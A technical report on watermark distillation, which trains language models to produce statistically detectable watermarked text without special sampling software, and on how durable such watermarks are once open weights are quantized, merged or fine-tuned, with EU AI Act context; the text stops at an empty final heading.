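# Watermark distillation: training a language model to write watermarked text by itself

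## How text watermarks work, and why open-weight models escape them

Watermark distillation trains a language model to write text with a hidden statistical mark, a slight bias in word choice. Readers are not meant to notice the bias, but a program with the secret key can count the favoured words and calculate how unlikely that count would be in ordinary text. Most text watermarks come from separate software that biases each word choice while the model runs, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without that software. Gu, Li and colleagues proposed moving the bias into the model itself in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). A student model learns to imitate a teacher whose output carries the watermark, then writes watermarked text without special software. What the student must learn depends on how the teacher's watermark works.

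### From next-token probabilities to a watermark

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, determine only these probabilities. Separate code, called the sampler, draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

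A decoding-based watermark sits between the probabilities and the draw. In the notation of Gu and colleagues it is a function

$$f_w(p, x, \xi) = p'$$

which takes the model's next-token probabilities $p$, the preceding text $x$ and a watermark key $\xi$, and returns altered probabilities $p'$ for the sampler to draw from. The key is a secret value that fixes which tokens the watermark favours at each point. A second function, the detector $f_d(x, \xi)$, needs only a finished text and the key, not the model. It returns a p-value: the probability that text unrelated to the key would show a signal at least this strong.

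A detector with its p-value threshold at 0.01 will flag about one unwatermarked text in a hundred, which does not mean that a flagged text is 99% likely to be machine-written. If 10 of 1,000 essays carry a watermark, that threshold produces about 10 false alarms and at most 10 correct detections, so anyone screening large amounts of text needs p-values far smaller than 0.01. The test also checks whether the text matches the watermark key, not who wrote it. A person could follow the watermarking algorithm by hand, and someone could train another model to imitate the watermark (spoofing).

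### KGW and a worked detection

Gu and colleagues worked with three decoding-based watermarks, which they named after the people who devised them. KGW, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, is the easiest to follow. Before each token, a hash function scrambles the previous $k$ tokens together with the key, and the result splits the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a green list, which holds a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The watermark then adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token:

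$$\ell_i' = \ell_i + \delta \ \text{ if token } i \text{ is green}, \qquad \ell_i' = \ell_i \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The number $k$ is the context width. With $k = 1$, the green list depends only on the previous token. Zhao and colleagues proposed a variant with $k = 0$, which uses one green list for the whole text.

Take $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$, and suppose that at some step the green tokens together hold 25% of the probability. Softmax works with exponentials, so adding 2 to a logit multiplies that token's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The green share becomes

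$$\frac{0.25 \times 7.39}{0.25 \times 7.39 + 0.75} \approx 0.71.$$

The detector recomputes the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 50 should be green, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 6.1$. A text with 90 green tokens is about 6.5 standard deviations above that, and the chance of reaching 90 by luck is below one in a billion. Since 90 out of 200 is only 45%, well short of 71%, a text can be clearly detectable even if the watermark had no effect at many steps.

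The bias toward green tokens has little effect at many steps, because much of any text is predictable. Suppose the model gives 99% of the probability to a single token, such as the second half of a name it has just begun. That token is red three times in four, and the bias on the green tokens in the remaining 1% is too weak to displace it. Averaged over possible green lists, the chance of a green token at such a step rises from 25% to only about 26%, compared with 71% where the model has real alternatives. Code, quotations and stock phrases therefore carry little signal per token, and a short or formulaic text may carry too little to detect. On 200-token continuations of news articles by Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, Gu and colleagues found a median p-value of $4 \times 10^{-18}$ for KGW with $k = 1$ and $\delta = 2$. This fits the pattern, since a p-value of that size corresponds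 to a little over 100 green tokens out of 200, fewer than the 142 expected if the chance of green were 71% at every step.

### Aar and KTH

The other two schemes leave the logits alone and take over the random draw. In Aar, which Scott Aaronson proposed, the hash of the previous $k$ tokens and the key gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token that maximises

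$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose token A has probability 0.9 and score 0.5, while token B has probability 0.1 and score 0.95. A comes out at $0.5^{1/0.9} \approx 0.46$ and B at $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so the sampler writes B. Had B's score been 0.9, its result would have been 0.35 and A would have won. An unlikely token wins only with a very high score, and that is what the detector looks for: scores that run higher than the average of 0.5 in ordinary text.

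Predictable text weakens this signal too. Under Aar's rule, a chosen token that the model gave probability $p$ has an average score of $1/(1+p)$. This average is 0.91 for a token with 10% probability and 0.503 for one with 99%, which is almost the same as the average for unwatermarked text.

KTH, from Kuditipudi and colleagues, uses the same rule but does not hash the preceding text. The key is a long list of score tables, $\xi^{(1)}, \dots, \xi^{(m)}$, and the sampler reads the $j$-th table when it picks the $j$-th token:

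$$\text{choose the } i \text{ that maximises } \left(\xi_i^{(j)}\right)^{1/p_i}.$$

If every text began at the first table, the same prompt would always produce the same continuation. To avoid this, the sampler can start each text at a random point in the list and return to the beginning when it reaches the end. The number of permitted starting points, $s$, is adjustable; Gu and colleagues used a list of 256 tables and varied $s$ from 1 to 256. The detector is not given the starting point, and someone may have inserted or deleted words, so it searches for the best alignment between the text and the list. It then compares the result with the same search on unwatermarked texts. With $T$ such reference texts, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(T+1)$. Gu and colleagues used 10,000, so their KTH p-values cannot fall below about 0.0001, however strong the watermark is.

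Editing damages the hashing schemes' watermarks more easily. In Aar, changing one token alters the scores at $k + 1$ positions, its own and the next $k$, so a larger $k$ makes the watermark easier to damage. But a small $k$ lowers the quality of the text.

### Distortion, and what a fixed key leaves behind

Distortion is the extent to which a watermark changes what the model writes. KGW distorts text by design. Suppose a token has probability 0.5 and the other half is spread thinly over many tokens. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$, its probability rises to about 0.74 when it is green and falls to about 0.28 when it is red. Over many random green lists it averages about 0.39, which is lower than the original 0.5.

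Aar avoids this fault on average. Maximising $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is the same as minimising $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$. If $r_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $p_i$. Among independent exponential variables, the probability that variable $i$ is the smallest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates sum to one, so that probability is exactly $p_i$. Averaged over random keys, each token is therefore chosen with the probability the model assigned to it, which is what "distortion-free" means.

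A deployed watermark, however, has one fixed key, so the scores in Aar depend only on the last $k$ tokens. Whenever those tokens recur with similar probabilities for the next token, the sampler makes the same choice, and the text can fall into a loop. The table gives Gu and colleagues' measurements on 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B. Perplexity measures how poorly a reference model, here the larger Llama 2 13B, predicts a text; lower usually means more fluent. The last column is the share of three-token sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one.

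| Watermark | Median p-value | Perplexity | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 11.8 | 3% |
| KGW, $k=1$, $\delta=1$ | $10^{-5}$ | 12.7 | 3% |
| KGW, $k=1$, $\delta=2$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | 16.5 | 4% |
| Aar, $k=2$ | $10^{-75}$ | 6.5 | 34% |
| Aar, $k=4$ | $4 \times 10^{-72}$ | 10.7 | 9% |
| KTH, $s=1$ | $10^{-4}$ (the floor) | 10.5 | 3% |
| KTH, $s=256$ | $10^{-4}$ (the floor) | 10.8 | 3% |

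Aar with $k = 2$ has a low perplexity of 6.5 because its text is repetitive and therefore easy to predict, not because the text is good. For KGW, doubling $\delta$ makes the watermark much easier to detect but the text noticeably less natural.

Watermark distillation depends on the regularity that a fixed key leaves in the teacher's text, although that regularity is a defect in the writing. Under KGW with $k = 1$, a particular quarter of the vocabulary is more likely than it should be after the word "the" in every text the teacher writes. A student trained on enough of those texts can learn this preference without the key. The amount of text it needs depends on the context width $k$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there is one green list to learn at $k = 0$, 32,000 at $k = 1$, and about a billion at $k = 2$.

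### Running the weights without the watermark

All three schemes are implemented in the sampler. This is no weakness when a company hosts the model, because the company runs the sampler and users receive only the finished text. Anthropic provides its Claude models this way, and in August 2026 it explained how it would mark their text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. To generate text, a user loads the weights, computes $p$ for the next token and samples from it. The function $f_w$ is an extra step in that loop, so a user can avoid the watermark by leaving the step out, without finding the key or paraphrasing the output. Users may also leave it out by accident. Gu and colleagues point out that the library a user chooses for running the model may turn watermarking off by default or not implement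 it.

A weights-based watermark removes the extra step because the weights produce probabilities that already lean towards the favoured tokens, so the ordinary sampler generates text with a low p-value. Gu and colleagues obtained such weights in two ways: by training the student to match the teacher's watermarked probabilities, and by fine-tuning it on text the watermarked teacher had generated. Deployment is also simpler, since existing software only has to load different weights. However, the watermark is now in the weights, which the user can edit.

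### Open weights under the EU AI Act

This gap matters in practice because of European law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

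A voluntary code of practice spells out how providers can comply, and its treatment of open weights changed sharply between drafts. Under the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025), written by independent experts, signatories releasing open-weight models "will implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training", which in effect commits them to weights-based watermarking. According to the glossary, the security of such a mark is inherently limited because the key "must at least implicitly be shipped with the model".

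The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) released in March, dropped the measure on open weights but still listed training as a stage at which signatories might embed a watermark. The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) of 10 June, also has no measure on open-weight models among its rules for providers. Companies that supply generative models "are encouraged to implement watermarking at the model level", and the Code defines "encouraged" as recommended but purely voluntary. It defines "model watermarking" as adding a watermark during inference, while the model is running, which this report calls a decoding-based watermark. The Code's examples of techniques no longer include watermarks embedded during training, but it allows any alternative that a signatory can show to be as good.

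Slaughter and May (2026) read the retreat as bringing the Code into line with Article 50, which binds providers of systems, not providers of models. According to Reed Smith, the Commission's guidelines keep even open-source AI systems under Article 50 but distinguish them from open-source components such as models. A company that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights therefore has to mark the chatbot's output, which it can do with KGW or any other decoding-based scheme. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories to the Code includes Meta and Mistral, which both develop open-weight models.

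The final Code changes little for a user who runs only the model's weights. It relaxes one rule for providers of free and open-source models, which concerns metadata, the labels attached to a file. Other providers must prohibit users from removing metadata, but these providers need only say in their documentation that leaving it in place is good practice. Raw text carries no metadata, so the European Commission accepts a watermark as its only mark, and requires no mark on texts shorter than 200 tokens. If the weights hold no watermark and the user runs them with an ordinary sampler, the text has no mark at all.

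## Training a student to produce the watermark

Gu and colleagues train the student in two ways. Logit-based distillation uses the watermarked teacher's full next-token probabilities, while sampling-based distillation uses only text the teacher has generated.

### Logit-based distillation

The student trains on ordinary human text, such as web pages. At each position in a passage, the teacher reads the tokens so far and computes its probabilities $p$, and the watermarking function turns them into $p' = f_w(p, x, \xi)$. The student reads the same tokens and computes its own probabilities $q$. Training adjusts the student's weights so that $q$ moves closer to $p'$, and the teacher's weights stay fixed. The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

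$$D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p'_i \ln \frac{p'_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows when the student gives too little probability to tokens that the watermarked teacher favours. The loss adds up the divergence over every position $t$ in a text and averages the totals over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}(p'_t \,\|\, q_t).$$

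Take the earlier KGW example, in which a bias of $\delta = 2$ raises the green tokens' share of the probability from 25% to 71%. The bias multiplies all green tokens by one factor and all red tokens by another, so only the two totals matter. A student that starts as an exact copy of the unwatermarked teacher has a divergence of

$$0.71 \ln\frac{0.71}{0.25} + 0.29 \ln\frac{0.29}{0.75} \approx 0.47.$$

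With $\delta = 1$, the green share rises only to 48% and the divergence is about 0.12, so each step gives the student much less to learn from.

This loss does not use the token that comes next in the human text, only the context before it, so the text need not carry a watermark. There is a slight mismatch because the finished student will continue its own watermarked text rather than human text, but Gu and colleagues found that their students learned the watermark anyway. The method can only be used when the teacher's logits are available and both models share a vocabulary, so that each entry of $p'$ has a counterpart in $q$.

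### Sampling-based distillation

Here the teacher first writes a large number of texts with its watermark switched on. The student then trains on them in the standard way, by learning to predict each next token $x_t$ from the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} -\ln q_t(x_t).$$

This method needs only the teacher's text, and the two models can have different vocabularies. Its first stage is slow, however, because it generates text token by token.

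Both losses train the student towards the same target distribution, $p'$. If $x_t$ is drawn at random from $p'$, the average of $-\ln q_t(x_t)$ equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p'$, which does not depend on the student. But a single draw carries less information than the full distribution. After the word "the", logit-based training gives the student a target for every token in the vocabulary, while sampling-based training gives it only one token, which may well be red.

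For Aar and KTH even this difference disappears. Once the key is fixed, both schemes choose the next token deterministically, so $p'$ gives probability 1 to a single token $i^*$ and 0 to all the others. Every term of the KL sum except one is then zero, and what remains is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, q) = 1 \cdot \ln\frac{1}{q_{i^*}} = -\ln q_{i^*}.$$

This is the sampling-based loss for the token $i^*$. For these two schemes, the methods differ only in whether humans or the teacher wrote the preceding text.

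### Results on Llama 2 7B

Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. The logit-based students trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 5,000 steps of 64 passages with 512 tokens each, or about 164 million tokens. For the sampling-based students, the teacher wrote 640,000 passages of 256 tokens, the same total. Training on four Nvidia A100 chips took about six hours for the logit-based method and about four hours for the sampling-based one, not counting the time to generate the samples. Each student then wrote 5,000 continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long, with an ordinary sampler.

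The p-values in the table are medians. Each entry in the last two columns gives values for the decoding-based watermark, the logit-based student and the sampling-based student, in that order. Without a watermark, the same model has a median p-value of 0.5, a perplexity of 11.8 and 3% repeated three-token sequences.

| Watermark | Decoding | Logit-based | Sampling-based | Perplexity | Repeated sequences |
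|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, $k=0$, $\delta=2$ | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 17.5 / 17.3 / 20.3 | 5% / 5% / 5% |
| KGW, $k=1$, $\delta=2$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 16.5 / 17.6 / 19.2 | 4% / 3% / 4% |
| KGW, $k=2$, $\delta=2$ | $9 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 16.8 / 17.7 / 19.8 | 3% / 2% / 3% |
| KGW, $k=1$, $\delta=1$ | $10^{-5}$ | 0.007 | 0.02 | 12.7 / 13.1 / 14.9 | 3% / 3% / 3% |
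| Aar, $k=2$ | $10^{-75}$ | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ | 6.5 / 10.8 / 7.7 | 34% / 11% / 34% |
| Aar, $k=3$ | $5 \times 10^{-73}$ | 0.1 | 0.006 | 9.5 / 11.6 / 10.5 | 14% / 4% / 17% |
| Aar, $k=4$ | $4 \times 10^{-72}$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10.7 / 11.8 / 11.9 | 9% / 3% / 11% |
| KTH, $s=1$ | $10^{-4}$ (the floor) | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 10.5 / 16.5 / 15.1 | 3% / 4% / 3% |
| KTH, $s=256$ | $10^{-4}$ (the floor) | 0.08 | $10^{-4}$ | 10.8 / 11.3 / 11.3 | 3% / 4% / 4% |

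Students fully learn KGW when it uses a single fixed green list. With $k = 1$, their watermark is much weaker than the teacher's but still easy to detect in 200 tokens, and with $k = 2$ it is close to useless. Aar declines in the same way between $k = 2$ and $k = 4$.

Distillation also reduces text quality somewhat. At $k = 1$ and $\delta = 2$, the perplexity of KGW text rises from 16.5 to 17.6 or 19.2, depending on the method. The increase is larger for KTH with one starting point, from 10.5 to 16.5 or 15.1, so the student loses much of the fluency that makes KTH attractive as a decoding-based scheme.

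Later work at ETH Zurich reproduced the KGW result. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) detected 99% of texts from a Llama 2 7B student with $k = 1$, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unwatermarked texts. Their KTH student reached only 81%, and they left out Aar because of its effect on text quality. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) applied the logit-based method to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with $k = 1$ and $\delta = 2.3$. They detected 98.7% of its English texts with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. Perplexity rose from 3.81 to 5.39, slightly less than the 5.65 measured with the decoding-based watermark. The student's score fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 85.0% to 82.5% on GSM8K,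 a test of school mathematics.

### Why some watermarks are harder to learn

Gu and colleagues argue that, in general, watermarks with less distortion take more training to learn. In three settings they tested, p-values fell steadily as they increased training from 5 million to 164 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. When they trained the logit-based student for KGW with $k = 2$ five times longer and on more data, its median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012. But a detector with a threshold of 0.01 would still miss more than half of the student's 200-token texts.

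Distortion cannot fully explain the student's results, which range from $2 \times 10^{-17}$ to 0.1 even though KGW with $\delta = 2$ raises the teacher's perplexity by about the same amount at every $k$. The structure of the rule probably matters more. At $k = 0$ the student only has to raise the probability of the same tokens everywhere. At $k = 1$ it has to learn 32,000 lists, and the 164 million training tokens provide about 5,000 examples of each on average, though very unevenly.

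At $k = 2$, most of the billion or so possible pairs of preceding tokens never occur in training. Many pairs share a list, because Gu and colleagues used a hash that adds the ID numbers of the preceding tokens, so there are only about 64,000 different sums and at most that many lists. But token IDs are arbitrary, and two pairs with the same sum usually have nothing else in common. To use the shared lists, the student would have to work out the ID of every token and add the IDs in each pair. Otherwise it has to memorise the pairs one by one.

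The quality figures fit this account. A student that cannot predict which green list applies minimizes either loss by averaging the teacher's probabilities over all the lists. For KGW, that average is flatter than the original probabilities, so the student for $k = 2$ loses nearly as much fluency as the watermark itself causes, with a perplexity of 17.7, but its text has hardly any of the watermark's signal. Aar is distortion-free on average, so the logit-based student for Aar with $k = 4$ writes like the unwatermarked model and has the same perplexity of 11.8.

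A student can learn Aar with $k = 2$ but not KGW with $k = 2$, even though both add up token IDs in the same way. This is probably because Aar's signal is much stronger. Aar singles out one token at each step, while KGW only makes some tokens more likely. The Aar teacher's median p-value is $10^{-75}$, so a student that learns only part of the pattern could still produce a detectable watermark.

With one starting point, KTH uses the same score table at the same position in every text, so the student can learn which tokens to prefer at each position. With 256 starting points, any table can apply at any position, and the preferences largely average out. The sampling-based student learns this version much better. Gu and colleagues measured how often a random watermarked text gives a stronger signal than a random human one, and got 97% for the sampling-based student and 85% for the logit-based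 one. They speculate that this is because each of the teacher's texts uses one starting point throughout, so the earlier tokens contain clues to it, whereas the human text used to train the logit-based student contains none. They similarly hypothesize that the sampling-based student becomes repetitive with Aar because it trains on whole repetitive texts, while the logit-based student sees only human text as context.

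Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, found the same decline with context width in students trained on far less data. They fine-tuned 1,200 students for each width on 1,900 watermarked solutions to mathematics problems, then ran a test that counts favoured tokens, with a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean models. The test detected 29% of the students at a width of 1, 12% at 2 and 1% at 3. Detection also depended on the teacher's temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax step. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens, which leaves the teacher few real choices in which to place a watermark. When Chang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 for the teacher's solutions, detection at a width of 1 fell from 43% to 7%, this time with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean models.

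### Other students, other samplers and edited text

The student can be smaller than the teacher and use a different tokenizer. Gu and colleagues used sampling-based distillation to train Pythia 1.4B on text from Llama 2 7B, which took about three hours on one A100. To detect the watermark, they retokenized the student's text with Llama 2's tokenizer, and found median p-values of $2 \times 10^{-17}$ for KGW with $k = 0$, $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with $k = 1$ and 0.1 with $k = 2$. Fluency suffered much more than before. Pythia's perplexity is 26.4 without a watermark and 34.7 with decoding-based KGW at $k = 1$, but 56.0 after distillation.

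A much smaller set of samples can be enough. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes two watermarked teachers, OLMoE and DeepSeek. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The student, Llama 3 8B Instruct, has no such subnetworks. It trained on 40,000 texts of 512 tokens, about an eighth of the tokens that Gu and colleagues used. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of the students' texts as watermarked, compared with about 1.4% for control students trained on unwatermarked text.

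A student trained on web pages keeps its watermark when it writes about other subjects, although the signal is weaker. For KGW with $k = 1$ and $\delta = 2$, Gu and colleagues' logit-based student had a median p-value of $10^{-7}$ on Wikipedia articles and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ on scientific papers, compared with $7 \times 10^{-9}$ on news. Scharff and colleagues instead trained their student on a mix of English, German, mathematics and code, and detected the watermark in 98.8% of its German texts and 95.8% of its mathematical ones.

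Users of open weights choose their own sampling settings, so Gu and colleagues also varied these. The watermark was stronger at lower temperatures. The p-value of the same KGW student fell from $7 \times 10^{-9}$ at temperature 1 to $10^{-11}$ at 0.5, and to $10^{-12}$ under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw, also lowered the p-value. The temperature effect makes sense if the student has learned to add a small bonus to green logits, because halving the temperature doubles that bonus along with every other difference between logits. In the teacher's training samples, however, a low temperature weakens the watermark.

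To test robustness to editing, Gu and colleagues deleted a random share of the tokens in each text and inserted random tokens elsewhere. All three schemes remained detectable with up to about 20–30% of tokens edited, and KTH remained clearly the most robust up to about 60–70%. Paraphrasing is a more realistic threat than random edits. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) had a language model rewrite texts from distilled KGW students. This reduced the share of texts detected from about 99% to about 60%, at a 1% false-positive rate.

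### Biasing only the likely tokens

Scharff and colleagues changed the student's training target by adding $\delta$ only to green tokens among the teacher's 100 most probable tokens. Standard KGW also adds $\delta$ to thousands of green tokens that make no sense in the context.

The restriction probably keeps nonsensical tokens from gaining probability. Suppose one red token holds 98% of the probability and the other 2% is spread over tokens outside the top 100. With $\delta = 2.3$, standard KGW multiplies the weight of the green tokens among these by about ten, so the chance of drawing one of the unlikely tokens rises from 2% to about 6%, whereas with the restriction it stays at 2%.

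In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, Scharff and colleagues found that the restriction lowered perplexity and changed the detection rate by at most about two percentage points. Perplexity was 5.90 with the bias on the top 100 tokens and 6.45 with it on the top 500. There is less evidence for larger models. Their 8-billion-parameter student with the restriction had a slightly higher English perplexity than the one without it (5.69 against 5.39), but the restricted student had also been trained further to protect the watermark when users merge models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the restriction.

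### Choosing a method and checking the result

The choice of method depends mostly on access to the teacher. Logit-based distillation suits a developer preparing to release its own model, who has the logits and can start the student as a copy of the teacher. It avoids generating hundreds of thousands of samples, and for KGW it gave lower p-values and lower perplexity than sampling-based distillation. Sampling-based distillation is for people who have only the teacher's text, or whose student uses a different vocabulary. Sampling the teacher at temperature 1 is preferable when possible.

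KGW with $k = 1$ and $\delta$ around 2 is the best-tested choice. A smaller $\delta$ makes the text read better but requires longer texts for reliable detection. Setting $k = 0$ gives a stronger signal, and *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proves that the scheme withstands editing and paraphrasing. But $k = 0$ uses a single fixed list, which Bakshi and colleagues point out is easier for outsiders to reconstruct. A larger $k$ hides the lists better, but the student barely learns them, and *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that small context widths also hold up best when a machine paraphrases the text. Aar with $k = 2$ produces detectable but repetitive text. KTH is learnable mainly with few starting points, which is also when it reduces fluency most.

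A developer that has not yet published its original weights can use OpenStamp instead of distillation. This method, by Bakshi and colleagues, builds a KGW-like bias directly into the model's last layer. At a perplexity of about 13.3 and a 1% false positive rate, they detected over 99% of OpenStamp's texts, compared with 45–55% for distilled KGW and GaussMark, another weights-based method. But OpenStamp's score is not a p-value, and its detector has to run both the watermarked and the original model, while the detector for distilled KGW needs only the text and the key.

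To check that a student has learned the watermark, the developer can generate several hundred texts from it with an ordinary sampler and run the detector on them. The median p-value should be far below 0.5, and perplexity and repetition should be close to the teacher's. Repetitive text can make the p-value too low, because a phrase that happens to contain favoured tokens counts again each time it recurs. The token-counting test that Chang and colleagues used avoids this by scoring each combination of context and token only once.

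Two controls guard against a faulty detector. One is to train a second student on the teacher's unwatermarked text, as in *WoE Wrote It?*. The detector should flag this student's text no more often than its threshold allows. The other control is to repeat the test with decoy keys that the teacher never used. In their own detector, Chang and colleagues ranked the real key against 999 decoys, so ranking first corresponds to a p-value of 0.001.

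*TextSeal* (2026) tests the student without having it generate text. The tester feeds the student the watermarked training texts, records its most probable next token at each position, and uses the key to check whether these predictions lean towards favoured tokens. If they also lean that way on watermarked texts outside the training set, the student has learned the rule and not just memorised passages.

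## Releasing the weights: which changes remove the watermark

A developer can check a student's watermark before release, but users can change the weights afterwards. Durability is how well a weights-based watermark survives such changes. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their logit-based students (trained them further) for 2,500 steps on ordinary web text, the students lost the watermark. They pointed out that some models, such as chat models already trained to follow instructions, may not need a durable watermark because users are unlikely to fine-tune them.

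### What users do with open weights

Modified models are common. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that people use open weights largely to make and share edited versions, citing almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with over 200 million downloads. Scharff and colleagues report over 40,000 merged models there. Chat models get modified too. For example, FuseChat, one of the community models in their tests, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Gu and colleagues' argument therefore applies only to people who run a chat model as released.

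Users change weights in four main ways. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually eight or four, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, without any training, to give one model the abilities of several. Fine-tuning trains the model further. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the weights and trains a small correction to selected weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 16.8 million weights, a LoRA correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers.

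Gloaguen and colleagues applied all four to distilled students of Llama 2 7B. The table gives the share of 200-token texts detected as watermarked, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unwatermarked texts, so a model with no watermark left would score about 5%. Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance.

| Change to the weights | Distilled KGW, $k=1$ | Distilled KTH |
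|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% |
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 98–99% | 76–85% |
| Pruning of 20% or 50% of weights | 98–100% | 76–89% |
| Merge, 30% unwatermarked model | 82% | 18% |
| Merge, 50% unwatermarked model | 50% | 15% |
| Merge, 70% unwatermarked model | 17% | 11% |
| LoRA on web text, 500 / 2,500 steps | 76% / 52% | 14% / 13% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 / 2,500 steps | 35% / 22% | 9% / 10% |
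| LoRA on mathematics, 500 / 2,500 steps | 99% / 99% | 58% / 47% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 / 2,500 steps | 75% / 55% | 18% / 12% |

Quantization and pruning do little harm to the watermark because both are designed to keep the compressed model's behaviour close to the original's. Bakshi and colleagues confirmed this for quantization with a stricter threshold, which wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. They detected 98.6% of a distilled KGW student's texts before quantization and 97.6% after reducing the weights to four bits.

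The merges in the table use SLERP, spherical linear interpolation. If $\theta_{\text{wm}}$ are the watermarked weights, $\theta_0$ the original ones, $\Omega$ the angle between them and $t$ the share of the original, the merged weights are

$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{wm}} + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_0.$$

When the two sets of weights are close together, this is nearly the weighted average $(1-t)\theta_{\text{wm}} + t\theta_0$, so an equal merge keeps about half of the change from distillation. The watermark appears to lose more than half of its strength. Gu and colleagues trained a student with half the bias ($\delta = 1$ instead of 2), and its median p-value was 0.007. A detection rate of 50% at a 5% threshold implies a median p-value of about 0.05, which is weaker evidence of a watermark.

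Full fine-tuning on web text damages the watermark most, and it takes little data. The first 500 steps used about 8 million tokens, a twentieth of the amount used for distillation, and reduced detection from 99% to 35%. Only about a quarter of the tokens in ordinary text are green, so training on it pulls the student's probabilities back towards their original values. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *PRO* by fine-tuning a watermarked Llama 3 8B on three kinds of text. Watermarked text preserved the watermark, ordinary text removed most of it, and text written to contain mostly red tokens also weakened it considerably. LoRA did less damage in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, probably because it changed only the attention layers and could adjust them only in limited ways.

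### Losses in the fine-tuned domain

The mathematics rows in the table make the watermarks look too durable, because Gloaguen and colleagues measured detection on continuations of news articles. Someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics. When the researchers tested the fine-tuned models on answers to mathematics problems, none of the watermarks they studied was durable.

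Scharff and colleagues measured the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with distilled KGW. They fully fine-tuned separate copies on German, mathematics and French, then tested each in three domains with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts.

| Fine-tuned on | English texts detected | German texts detected | Mathematical texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
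| German | 35.4% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Mathematics | 34.9% | 41.4% | 21.4% |
| French | 52.0% | 42.2% | 21.0% |

Fine-tuning on German weakens the watermark most in German text, and fine-tuning on mathematics weakens it most in mathematical text. But the watermark in mathematical text is just as weak after fine-tuning on French, so the fine-tuning data cannot be the only cause. Mathematical solutions are also more predictable than prose, so a watermark can influence fewer of the word choices.

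Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, produces an even larger gap. Bakshi and colleagues used LoRA to train a distilled KGW version of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a public set of such examples. At a 1% false-positive rate, they still detected the watermark in 95% of the model's news continuations, but in only 9% of its answers to instructions. The 9% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so detection varied widely between runs. Two other weights-based watermarks remained detectable in about 70% of the answers, so predictable answers alone don't explain the low rate.

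### Training for durability

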